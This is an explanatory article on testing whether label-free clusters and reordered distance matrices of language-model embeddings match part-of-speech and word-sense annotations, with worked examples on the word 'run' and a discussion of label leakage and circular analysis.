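# Checking label-free structure in language-model embeddings against withheld human annotations

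## What is compared when clusters are checked against human annotations?

A language model converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers, and words that behave alike in sentences tend to receive similar lists. Researchers can use a computer to group the words by the similarity of their lists, without any information about grammar or meaning, and then compare these groups with the ones annotators made for the same words by reading the sentences. If the computed groups line up with nouns and verbs, or with the different meanings of a single word, the numbers encode that distinction strongly enough for the sorting procedure to detect it without linguistic information.

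The word "run", for example, is a verb in "I can't run" and a noun in "they scored a run". The spelling is the same in both, so only the rest of the sentence can distinguish the two uses.

### Embeddings, layers and distances

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or token at one layer of its network. (A token is a unit of the model's input text, usually a whole common word or a piece of a rare one.) Older systems such as word2vec stored one embedding per vocabulary entry, so the noun "run" and the verb "run" shared a single vector. Current language models produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe these as vectors for word instances and the older kind as vectors for word types. An instance is one occurrence of a word in a text, together with its embedding,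 so a corpus with 500 occurrences of "run" yields 500 instances.

Each instance also has a different vector at every layer. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, starts by looking up a stored vector for each token. Each layer then updates that vector with information from other tokens in the passage. In the 12-layer version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, each vector has 768 numbers. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, explain that a single pass of the text through the network produces all of these vectors, or 13 per token for BERT, counting the initial lookup. At the lookup stage, all instances of "run" have the same vector, apart from an adjustment for position. Any difference between its noun and verb instances that appears in later layers must therefore come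 from the context.

In BERT, the words on both sides of a word contribute to its embedding, but in GPT-type models only earlier words do. At each layer of a GPT-type model, a "Run" that opens a text therefore has the same embedding whether the next word is "home" or "totals". Marques and colleagues warn that weak separation in such a model may reflect the word's position in its sentence.

To group instances, researchers need a distance between vectors. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to n coordinates:

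d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It divides the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products by the two vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Cosine and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently. For example, if a = (1, 2), b = (2, 4) and c = (2, 1), then a is nearer to c (1.41) than to b (2.24) by Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, a is nearer to b (0) than to c (0.2), because b is twice as long as a but points in the same direction.

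Marques and colleagues prefer cosine because a vector's length varies with the word's frequency, its position and the scaling inside the network, none of which is evidence about meaning. But Jurafsky and Martin note that in the final layer of BERT and similar models, even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, partly because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the calculation. Researchers usually correct for this by first standardising each coordinate, subtracting its mean over the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. If they then scale all vectors to length 1, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance matters much less, because squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance and both rank neighbours in the same order.

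### Part-of-speech tags and sense labels

An annotation is a category that a person assigned to an instance. It applies to a word as used in a particular sentence, not to its dictionary entry. Levshina (2023) gives the example of "play", which is a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

Two sets of part-of-speech tags are widely used for English. Universal Dependencies is a community project that applies one scheme to many languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme, which gives each word a lemma (its dictionary form), one tag from a fixed list of 17, and a set of features such as tense or number. The Penn Treebank tagset is older and specific to English, and it makes finer distinctions, with 36 core tags. In *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) tag the following sentence with both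 sets.

| Word | Universal Dependencies | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| There | PRON (pronoun) | EX (existential "there") |
| are | VERB | VBP (present tense, not third person singular) |
| 70 | NUM (numeral) | CD (cardinal number) |
| children | NOUN | NNS (plural noun) |
| there | ADV (adverb) | RB (adverb) |

The number of categories for "run" depends on the tagset. Universal Dependencies has two, NOUN and VERB. The Penn scheme has one tag for the singular noun and three for the verb: VB in "I can't run", VBP in "they run" and VBN in "they have run". A clustering that perfectly separates nouns from verbs would match Universal Dependencies but only partly match Penn.

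The boundaries between some tags are also unclear. The Universal Dependencies guidelines for the VERB tag allow annotators to label gerunds and infinitives VERB or NOUN, depending on the language and context. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy on English tagging at about 97 percent, so a few mismatches in any check may be annotator errors.

Sense labels record meaning. The standard inventory is WordNet, a large database that lists numbered senses for each lemma, with a short definition of each. It has 16 senses for the noun "run", among them a score in baseball, a political campaign and an unbroken sequence, and 41 for the verb. The main English corpus with such labels is SemCor, in which annotators tagged more than 226,000 words by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, give this sentence from it, here with the sense numbers in brackets:

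You will find (9) that avocado (1) is (1) unlike (1) other (1) fruit (1) you have ever (1) tasted (2)

"You", "will", "that" and "have" have no label because WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A sample of annotated sentences on R-universe, a host for R software packages, includes "I can't run" and a sentence about a soprano who "ran across stage while singing". Both verbs are labeled with the first verb sense of "run", moving fast on foot. They share a lemma and a sense but differ in word form, so researchers who collect instances of "run" must decide whether they mean the spelling or the lemma.

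According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor* page, SemCor's annotators labelled 352 texts from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961, using WordNet 1.6, and a program later converted their labels to version 3.0. This history matters for close comparisons. WordNet's sense divisions also rest on judgement. One test that Jurafsky and Martin describe is to combine two uses of a word in one sentence. "She ran a mile and a bakery" sounds wrong, which suggests two senses of "run", but many of WordNet's distinctions are much finer than that. Embeddings form a continuous space with no built-in boundaries between senses, so some disagreement with a discrete list of senses is likely even where the model captures meaning well.

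### The check in five steps

1. Choose the instances. For the running example, a researcher collects a few hundred sentences containing "run" from an annotated corpus and sets the tags aside. Keeping to one spelling has a purpose. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving every English word its most frequent tag, with no regard to the sentence, is already right about 92 percent of the time. In a sample of many different words, clusters that merely collected identical spellings could therefore agree well with the tags.

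2. Extract the vectors. The researcher feeds each sentence to the model and saves the embedding of "run" at a chosen layer. Longer words need a further rule, because the model may split them into pieces: one can keep the vector of the last piece, or of the piece where the word begins. Some researchers average the last four layers instead of choosing one.

3. Build a structure from the distances alone.

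4. Freeze it. The researcher records the layer, the distance measure, the number of groups and the place of every instance, so that no later adjustment can drift toward the labels. Marques and colleagues apply the same discipline to the categories themselves, which they fix before extracting a single vector.

5. Reveal the labels and score the match.

The structure in step 3 can be a set of clusters, an ordered matrix or a projection. Clusters divide the instances into groups whose members lie close together. An ordered matrix is a table of all pairwise distances, with rows and columns rearranged by a program so that similar instances are next to each other. A projection is a two-dimensional picture of the vectors. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one for BERT embeddings of "die", in which the singular of "dice", the English verb and the German article occupy separate regions.

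Clusters are the easiest of these to score, and k-means is a common way to make them. The researcher picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Agglomerative clustering, another family of methods, starts with each instance in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters.

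The resulting clusters have no names. Suppose that 100 instances of "run" comprise 60 verbs and 40 nouns, and that k-means with k = 2 puts 55 verbs and 5 nouns in one cluster and 5 verbs and 35 nouns in the other. If the researcher matches the first cluster to verbs and the second to nouns, 90 instances agree. Calling every instance a verb would already get 60, so researchers normally use scores that correct for chance. Suppose instead that there were three clusters, containing verbs, baseball runs and all other noun runs. The same frozen clusters can match one annotation well and another badly, because splitting the nouns counts as an error against part-of-speech tags but in the clustering's favour against sense labels.

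### Elman's network, probes and the case for leaving labels out

Elman (1990) used a precursor of this procedure in *Finding Structure in Time*, which introduced a small network that processes words one after another. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and trained the network to predict the next word. He encoded each word as a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, which carried no information about grammar or meaning. After training, he froze the network's connections, ran the text through again and saved the activity of the 150 hidden units, the layer between input and output, at every word. He averaged these patterns for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. Verbs fell on one main branch and nouns on the other. Further down, the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the verbs divided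 by whether they took an object.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that, because nouns occur in similar contexts, averages over many contexts could come out alike for all nouns even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered every pattern individually. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no instance landed in another word's branch. This answers the objection to averaging, but only a comparison with an untrained network could show how much training contributed. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a study of the same kind of network, found that many different clustering measures gave similar categories, which appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the word sequences. Elman's miniature language also had no words like "run," which can be a noun or a verb, so word class never varied for a given spelling.

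Later researchers relied mostly on probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled embeddings to predict the label. A probe's accuracy on new instances indicates whether the label can be recovered from the vectors. A label-free check is stricter because it tests whether the category already organises the distances between vectors. Suppose each instance of "run" had just two coordinates. The first is +1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, and the second is +5 in sports reports and −5 in all other texts. A probe could learn to use the first coordinate and classify every instance correctly as a noun or verb. But two verbs from different kinds of text would lie 10 units apart, and a noun and a verb from the same kind of text only 2, so clustering into two groups would separate sports reports from everything else and barely reflect part of speech. A poor match in a label-free check is therefore weak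 evidence that a model lacks the distinction.

Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, argued for working without labels. He objected that probes only confirm or disconfirm properties the researcher already had in mind, and that a probe with too much capacity can score well while reflecting the model's knowledge poorly. He used k-means to sort the BERT embeddings of whole corpora, between 75,000 and 250,000 vectors each, into 50 clusters, and built an interactive display in which users could work out what each cluster contained. To evaluate it, he had three computer science graduate students explore a book on Scottish cathedrals and abbeys. One quickly identified clusters of adjectives and nouns, and another found clusters of dates, religious words and words for parts of buildings.

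This is weak evidence about BERT, and Berger offered it as preliminary feedback on the design. The students named the clusters after reading the words in them, with no independent record of the right names. Part-of-speech tags and sense labels provide that record, as long as the clusters are final before anyone looks at the labels. But using them also brings back some of what Berger objected to in probes, because the score covers only categories that linguists had already written down. A cluster that follows some other regularity in the text will lower the score.

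## How does ordering a distance matrix reveal groups without labels?

Matrix reordering, or seriation, doesn't require a researcher to choose the number of clusters first, as k-means does. It arranges the instances in a line so that similar ones are next to each other, and any groups then appear as blocks in a table of distances. Blanco, Marín and Puerto (2025), in *Exact Matrix Seriation through Mathematical Optimization*, trace the idea to the archaeologist Flinders Petrie, who used it in 1899 to put assemblages of artefacts in chronological order. This works because assemblages with similar types of artefact probably come from similar periods, and it is most useful where absolute dates are lacking.

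### From distances to blocks

Suppose that a researcher has six instances of "run", named a to f in the order in which they occur in the corpus. A program computes the distance between every two embeddings and gets this table:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
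| d | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| f | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The program then looks for a permutation, which is a rearrangement of the six names, that puts similar rows together. It applies the same permutation to the columns, so that the zeros stay on the diagonal. One good result is a, d, f, b, c, e:

| | a | d | f | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
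| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| f | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Reordering moves the distances within the table without changing their values. For larger samples, the researcher draws the table as a heat map, colouring each cell darker for shorter distances. A heat map of the six instances would show two dark blocks on the diagonal and two pale blocks off it. The researcher then looks at the tags for the first time and finds that a, d and f are nouns and the other three are verbs.

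*ReorderBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes four patterns in reordered matrices, one of which is blocks on the diagonal. A dark block away from the diagonal means that two sets of instances are close to each other even though the order separates them. A dark cross, made of one row and one column, marks a single instance that is close to many others. Bands parallel to the diagonal indicate chains or cycles. Reordering can produce faint blocks even from random numbers.

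### What counts as a good order

The program needs a score to compare permutations. A simple one adds up the distances between neighbours. If π(i) is the instance in position i and there are n instances, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

L(π) = d(π(1), π(2)) + d(π(2), π(3)) + … + d(π(n − 1), π(n))

The corpus order a, b, c, d, e, f has L = 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.4. The order a, d, f, b, c, e has L = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6. This is the minimum, since any order must place a noun next to a verb at least once. Of the 720 possible orders, only the 72 that keep the nouns together and the verbs together reach it. The data therefore determine the two groups but not which noun should come first.

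With 300 instances there are 44,850 pairwise distances, but the score L uses only 299 of them. Other scores use the whole table. One family is based on an ideal pattern, the anti-Robinson matrix, in which distances never shrink as one moves away from the diagonal along a row or column. The second table above has this property, but the first does not, because in row a the distance falls from 0.8 at c to 0.2 at d. A program can count such violations and search for the order with the fewest.

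Some seriation theory assumes that a true order exists. In *Minimax optimal seriation in polynomial time*, Issartel, Giraud and Verzelen (2024) study how accurately one can recover a hidden order from a shuffled, noisy similarity matrix. For a class of well-behaved matrices, they give an efficient algorithm whose error shrinks at the best possible rate. Their assumption suits graves from successive centuries, but instances of the word "run" may have no natural sequence, so a researcher can read the blocks as groups without attaching meaning to the positions inside them.

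### Three ways to find an order

Checking every order soon becomes impossible. Twenty instances already have more than 10¹⁸ orders, even if an order and its reverse count as one. *dg2pix* (2020), which describes a system for displaying changing networks, notes that finding the optimal order is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The system therefore relies on heuristics. Zhu and colleagues describe exact algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Most researchers instead use approximations, which fall into a few families.

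Leaf ordering starts with the tree of merges that agglomerative clustering produces. The tree allows many orders, because swapping the two branches at any merge leaves it unchanged. Six instances have five merges and thus 2⁵ = 32 orders. Leaf ordering picks the one in which neighbouring leaves are most similar. This search is much smaller than a search over all possible orders, and it keeps every branch of the tree in one piece. However, a bad early merge is permanent, because swapping branches cannot separate two instances that the clustering joined too soon.

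Spectral methods give each instance a position on a number line and then sort by position. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MHeatmap*, explain the calculation. It starts from similarities A, with large values for close pairs, and looks for positions z that minimise

½ Σ Aₚq (zₚ − zq)²

where the sum runs over all pairs p and q. Strongly similar instances pay a high penalty for standing far apart. Two conditions prevent the useless solution of putting everything at one point: the positions must add up to 0 and their squares to 1. The solution is known as the Fiedler vector. If the similarity of two instances of "run" is 1 minus their distance, the three nouns in the example land at 0.41 and the three verbs at −0.41, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues point out that the sign is arbitrary, so an order and its mirror image are equivalent, and that for some matrices the solution is not unique.

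The travelling-salesman approach minimises L directly. It treats each instance as a city, uses the matrix for the distances between cities, and looks for the shortest route that visits every city once without returning to the start. Decades of work on this problem have produced good approximate solvers. But L includes only the distances between immediate neighbours, so the shortest route may leave a group after a few instances and return for the rest much later. The group then appears as two blocks on the diagonal, and a dark patch off the diagonal shows that they belong together.

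These methods can produce different pictures from the same distances. Blanco and colleagues criticise the common practice of optimising an order for one score and then judging it by another. According to *Simultaneous Matrix Orderings for Graph Collections* (2021), no known score reliably identifies the visually best or most useful order, even for a single matrix.

Tests with planted groups provide some evidence that reordering can reveal groups without labels. Wang and colleagues built 300 artificial matrices with known blocks, shuffled the rows and columns, and ran seven ordering methods on them without the block labels. Their new spectral method, designed for tables whose rows and columns list different things, had the best average on one standard score in all 15 conditions. These matrices were built to contain groups, whereas a study of embeddings must also test whether there are any.

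### Signatures and P.STAR

In *P.STAR* (Parameter-free Structure Analysis via Reordering), El-Assady, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) apply matrix reordering to the layers of a contextual language model. They represent each instance by the list of its distances to all the others in the sample, which they call its signature. Two instances are similar if their signatures are similar, so similarity does not depend only on the direct distance between them.

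In the example with six instances of "run", the signatures are the rows of the table. With the columns in the order a, d, f, b, c, e, three of them are:

- a (noun): 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8
- d (noun): 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8
- b (verb): 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.2

We can compare signatures by Euclidean distance. Nouns a and d differ by 0.2 in each of two entries, so their distance is √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28. Noun a and verb b differ in all six entries, by 0.8 in two entries and 0.6 in the other four, so their distance is √2.72 ≈ 1.65. A noun's signature is therefore about 5.8 times as far from a verb's as from another noun's, compared with 4 times for the distances in the original table.

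The ratio increases with sample size. With 50 nouns and 50 verbs at the same distances, it would be about 21, because each additional instance adds an entry in which a noun and a verb differ, while two nouns still differ in only two entries. Real distances are less regular, so each additional instance also adds a small random difference between two nouns, and the ratio levels off.

Signatures also reduce the influence of a single misleading distance. Suppose that distances within each group are 0.4 and that noun f is also 0.4 from verb b, while every other noun-verb pair is 0.8 apart. Direct distance places f as close to b as to the other nouns, but f's signature is 0.69 from theirs and 0.98 from b's, because f and b differ in their distances to the rest of the sample.

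The drawback is that the similarity of two instances now depends on which other instances are in the sample. If the researcher adds 200 instances from sports reports, every signature gains 200 entries that mostly measure closeness to sports writing. Two instances from the original sample can become less similar even though their embeddings have not changed. A sample dominated by one kind of text could therefore make groups based on topic clearer and groups based on grammar less clear.

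### What the ordered matrices show across layers

El-Assady and colleagues checked their groupings against part-of-speech and sense labels in two annotated datasets. They observed that lower layers emphasise part of speech and higher layers group instances by sense. They also used the method to find errors in the labels.

For "run", this would mean that a low layer has one block of nouns and one of verbs, and that a higher layer has separate blocks for baseball runs, political campaigns, running on foot and running a business. In WordNet, every sense belongs to a single part of speech, so sense blocks can fit inside the noun and verb blocks. A high layer can therefore agree well with sense labels and still separate nouns clearly from verbs. A block that mixed the two, with "she went for a run" next to "I run every morning", would be a stronger sign that meaning had replaced grammar as the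 basis for grouping. At the low layers, in a sample of many different words, shared spelling could produce some of the same blocks as shared part of speech.

El-Assady and colleagues present the layer pattern as consistent with previous research, and other visual studies of BERT broadly support the grammatical part. *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that BERT's middle layers best capture syntactic features such as sentence structure. *LayerFlow* (2025) places part-of-speech information in layers 2 to 5 and more complex syntax in the middle layers. *LayerFlow* tested its display, which projects each layer into two dimensions, on the word "active". In the middle layers, instances before a noun, as in "active volcano", formed one group, and instances after a linking verb, as in "is still active", formed another. Both uses are adjectives, so scoring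 these groups against coarse part-of-speech tags would count an accurate grammatical division as a mistake.

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, dispute the broader view that lower layers handle grammar and higher layers build up meaning. They searched for the main directions along which BERT's sentence representations vary and collected the sentences at the extremes. Even in the higher layers, the model mostly picked up various low-level features, many of them related to sentence complexity. They studied whole sentences rather than instances of words, so their finding does not directly contradict P.STAR. It does suggest a rival explanation to test: two senses of "run" might form separate blocks partly because one tends to occur in longer, more complicated sentences.

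To compare layers, the program can either order each layer's matrix separately or use one order for all of them. Separate orders show each layer's blocks as clearly as possible, but the same row may stand for a different instance in each picture. A shared order lets a reader follow each instance from layer to layer, but a layer whose groups differ from the others may look disordered. *Simultaneous Matrix Orderings for Graph Collections* studies shared orders and finds that they should be computed using the whole collection. It also suggests a compromise in which the order may change slightly from one matrix to the next.

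Colours are also hard to compare across layers. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) measured how embeddings change when one word replaces another. It found that raw distances at different layers were not comparable and used a separate normalisation factor for each layer. Without this correction, a layer could look darker just because all its vectors lie closer together.

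### Is the picture lossless?

El-Assady and colleagues describe their visualisation as lossless, which is right in the sense that reordering moves the distances to new cells without discarding any. A projection from hundreds of dimensions to two usually distorts many distances. The interactive guide *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* illustrates the risk with artificial data in ten clusters. Once the data are clustered in the original space, a sorted matrix clearly shows all ten, while PCA, a projection onto the directions of greatest variation, may merge some of them.

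An ordering cannot always place every pair of similar groups side by side. Suppose that instances of "run" differ equally by part of speech and by topic, which gives four groups: sports nouns, political nouns, political verbs and sports verbs. Each group is close to the two with which it shares a property, so the four form a ring with four close pairs. A line of four groups has only three pairs of neighbours, so the order above puts sports nouns and sports verbs at opposite ends. Their closeness still shows as a medium-dark block in the corner of the matrix, but a reader who scans the diagonal will see the division between nouns and verbs and miss the equally strong division by topic.

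A tree relaxes the restriction somewhat, because an item in it can have more than two neighbours. *StructLens* (2026) analyses the organisation of a model's token representations with maximum spanning trees, which connect all items through the strongest links that do not form a loop. Without loops, such a tree would also have to break the ring of four groups somewhere.

The blocks in an ordered matrix can also be hard to see. A sample of 2,000 instances produces a matrix with 2,000 rows and 4 million cells. An ordinary screen has fewer lines of pixels than that matrix has rows, so the software has to merge or skip some. Contrast can be poor as well. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measured distances between the vectors that five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, use to represent a context, and found a gap between zero and the smallest distance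 in every family. If all the distances between different instances lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and the colour scale runs from 0 to 0.8, all the structure falls in the top quarter of the scale. Stretching the scale makes the blocks visible, but it can also make a trivial difference look large.

The distance matrix also holds less information than the embeddings. Cosine distance ignores vector length, and neither cosine nor Euclidean distance records which coordinates make two instances differ. "Lossless" therefore describes only the step from the distance matrix to the picture.

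### Is the method free of parameters?

Reordering has an advantage over k-means because it does not need a number of clusters. But the researcher still chooses the model, the layers, the instances and the ordering algorithm. For signatures, the choice of instances affects every comparison. Zhu and colleagues describe how users often choose the algorithm by trial and error, because they do not know in advance which pattern the matrix contains.

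The effect of the distance measure varies. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compared tokens by Spearman distance, which depends on the ranking of a vector's coordinates and not on their exact values. Repeating its semantic experiments with cosine and Euclidean distance gave almost identical results. That study used input embeddings, which context has not yet influenced. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) studies vectors from inside the network and assumes that a few dominant directions obscure their semantic structure. It therefore compares cosine, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, and repeats the analysis after removing the strongest directions. Mahalanobis distance evens out the directions of greatest variation. Its corrections come from 1,200 pooled sentences without their category labels, so the distance measure can be chosen before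 anyone consults an annotation.

The last choice is where to divide the order into groups, which the researcher must do before scoring the result. In the six-instance example, the distances between neighbours are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same two groups. In a real matrix, the blocks often have no clear edges, and several boundaries look equally reasonable. A researcher who can already see the tags may choose the boundary that fits them best.

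## Why must the annotations stay hidden until the structure is fixed?

If a researcher chooses the boundary between groups because it matches the annotations, the match shows only that such a boundary existed. To be evidence about the embeddings, a match must come from a procedure that could have failed to produce one.

Suppose a program uses only the distances between their embeddings to divide 20 instances of "run", ten nouns and ten verbs, into two groups of ten. There are 92,378 ways to do this, and only one separates the nouns from the verbs. If the embeddings had no connection with part of speech, a perfect match would occur about once in 92,000 attempts, so finding one is strong evidence of a connection. A program that groups the instances by their tags will produce the same perfect match every time, whatever the embeddings contain.

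### Perfect matches from random numbers

Sorting a distance matrix by tag, with all the nouns first, and drawing the boundary after the last noun guarantees that the groups match the tags, even if the distances are random. The colours of the heat map are still informative, because the noun-noun cells will be darker than the noun-verb cells only if nouns are closer to each other than to verbs. That comparison is a legitimate use of the labels, but the order of the rows is not a finding, because the tags determined it.

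A projection fitted to the labels can be just as empty, for a less obvious reason. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller BERT model, consists of 768 weights and a constant c. It puts an instance on one side or the other according to the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + c

If this sum must equal exactly +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, each instance adds one linear equation in 769 unknowns. With up to 769 instances, the equations have a solution for any assignment of tags, as long as the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line or four on one plane.

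*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) explains the same fact with coloured dots. However the dots are coloured red or blue, a threshold can separate the colours for two dots on a line, a straight line for three dots on a plane, and a plane for four dots in space.

A researcher could therefore take 300 instances of "run", label each one a noun or a verb by coin toss, and find a direction along which all the "nouns" sit at +1 and all the "verbs" at −1. A plot along that direction would show two perfectly separate clumps. The guarantee ends beyond 769 points, but by a classical counting argument, flat boundaries can still separate half of all possible labellings of 1,538 points. Testing on new instances reveals the problem, because a boundary fitted to coin tosses will be right only about half the time on them.

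### How labels reach the analysis

Leakage is the usual term for label information reaching a step that should run without it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call the result circular analysis and describe three common causes: selecting, weighting and sorting data by criteria related to the result. Their main example shows how much selection can distort the results even when the later steps look careful.

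A brain-imaging study scanned people while they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select small volumes of brain tissue whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the scans into one half for training a classifier and one half for testing it. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers repeated the selection on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the earlier task result was an artifact of selecting volumes with the test scans included. Accuracy for the type of object had been inflated in the same way, but it remained significant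 at about 75 percent.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this kind of circular analysis in 57 (42 percent) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) used a broader definition of circularity, which includes presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimated that it had affected more than three thousand studies in the field over a decade.

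In work on embeddings, labels leak most directly through supervised methods. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, and UMAP has an optional mode that uses labels to arrange the points. Labels can also leak through the model itself if it was fine-tuned on sense-labelled sentences, in which case its embeddings are not label-free even if no later step uses labels.

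Annotations more commonly leak in through the choice of layer, distance measure, number of clusters or random seed. A researcher may compute each clustering without the annotations, but then compare all the clusterings with them and report the best match.

Suppose that a model has 12 layers, that none of them contains any information about the tags, and that the researcher tests each at the 5 percent level. Each test then has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

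1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Each layer of a real model updates the vectors from the layer before, so the layers are not independent, and neighbouring ones often produce similar clusters. If all 12 layers gave identical clusters, the chance of at least one false positive would be only 5 percent. If they formed three blocks of four, with identical results within a block and independent results between blocks, it would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. But researchers rarely vary only the layer. Trying three distance measures and five numbers of clusters on each layer turns 12 attempts into 180.

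The Bonferroni correction tests each of the 12 layers at 0.05/12, or about 0.4 percent, which keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5 percent however the layers are related. It is needlessly strict when the layers are very similar, and it does not correct the inflation that comes from reporting the best layer's score. If chance scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 12 independent ones will average about 0.05.

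An experiment with an untrained model shows the same problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because they had not corrected for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. It averages the model's token vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlates the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review was positive. Several combinations of layer and direction were nominally significant. The authors left out the correction on purpose and did not expect these correlations to survive it.

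Word sense induction, the task of grouping a word's instances by sense without sense labels, provides a case with real models. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) traces a leak in this field to its test collections. The collection for a 2010 competition had no development set (separate labelled data for choosing settings). A 2013 collection had one, but its senses were distributed so differently from those in the test set that teams who optimised their systems on it scored lower in the competition. Later researchers ignored this development set. Mosolova and colleagues criticise Amrami and Goldberg (2019) and Abdine and colleagues (2022) for tuning and comparing configurations on the test set. The published scores of such systems are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, although the scores alone don't show by how much.

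Label information can also enter through the choice of words and instances. Mosolova and colleagues point out that the popular collections contain too many words with several senses, so a system never has to discover which words are ambiguous. They also describe a 2024 study by Yavas and colleagues that clustered the nouns and verbs of SemCor after excluding words with one sense and senses with fewer than ten instances. Both exclusions require the labels. The result may be correct for common senses of ambiguous words, but it does not apply to ordinary text, which still contains the difficult cases.

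Choosing a sample is even riskier after a disappointing result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, notice that some became more active and others less, and split them by their initial activity. The neurons that started with low activity now appear to become more active. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because an unusually low first measurement tends to be followed by a higher one. A researcher makes a similar mistake by dropping short sentences from a sample of "run" because the clusters fit the tags poorly in those sentences.

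Choosing a projection gives researchers many more attempts at matching the labels, and they usually don't count them. A researcher who colours the points by tag, tries several projections and publishes the one with the cleanest colours has used the labels to choose the picture. Marques and colleagues avoid this in their toolkit for measuring how models separate a word's uses by calculating separation from the full vectors and using projections only as illustrations. They also report every layer, because in some models the senses of a word separate most clearly in the middle layers and move together again near the end.

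### Leaks that a locked file does not prevent

Anyone can read the labels in SemCor and the Universal Dependencies corpora, so "withheld" usually means that the labels influenced no decision. Locking the annotation file would not be enough, because a researcher can infer most of the labels from the sentences. If she divides the instances of "run" into five clusters, reads some sentences, notices that two of the clusters are about baseball and switches to four clusters, she has used sense labels without opening the file.

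A rule based only on the vectors can make this decision instead. Mosolova and colleagues use the silhouette score for one of their clustering methods. For each instance, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 for an instance deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. The program tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average. Similarly, a researcher can run k-means from 50 random starting points and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance to the cluster centres. Neither rule involves the tags, so the researcher can apply it as often as necessary.

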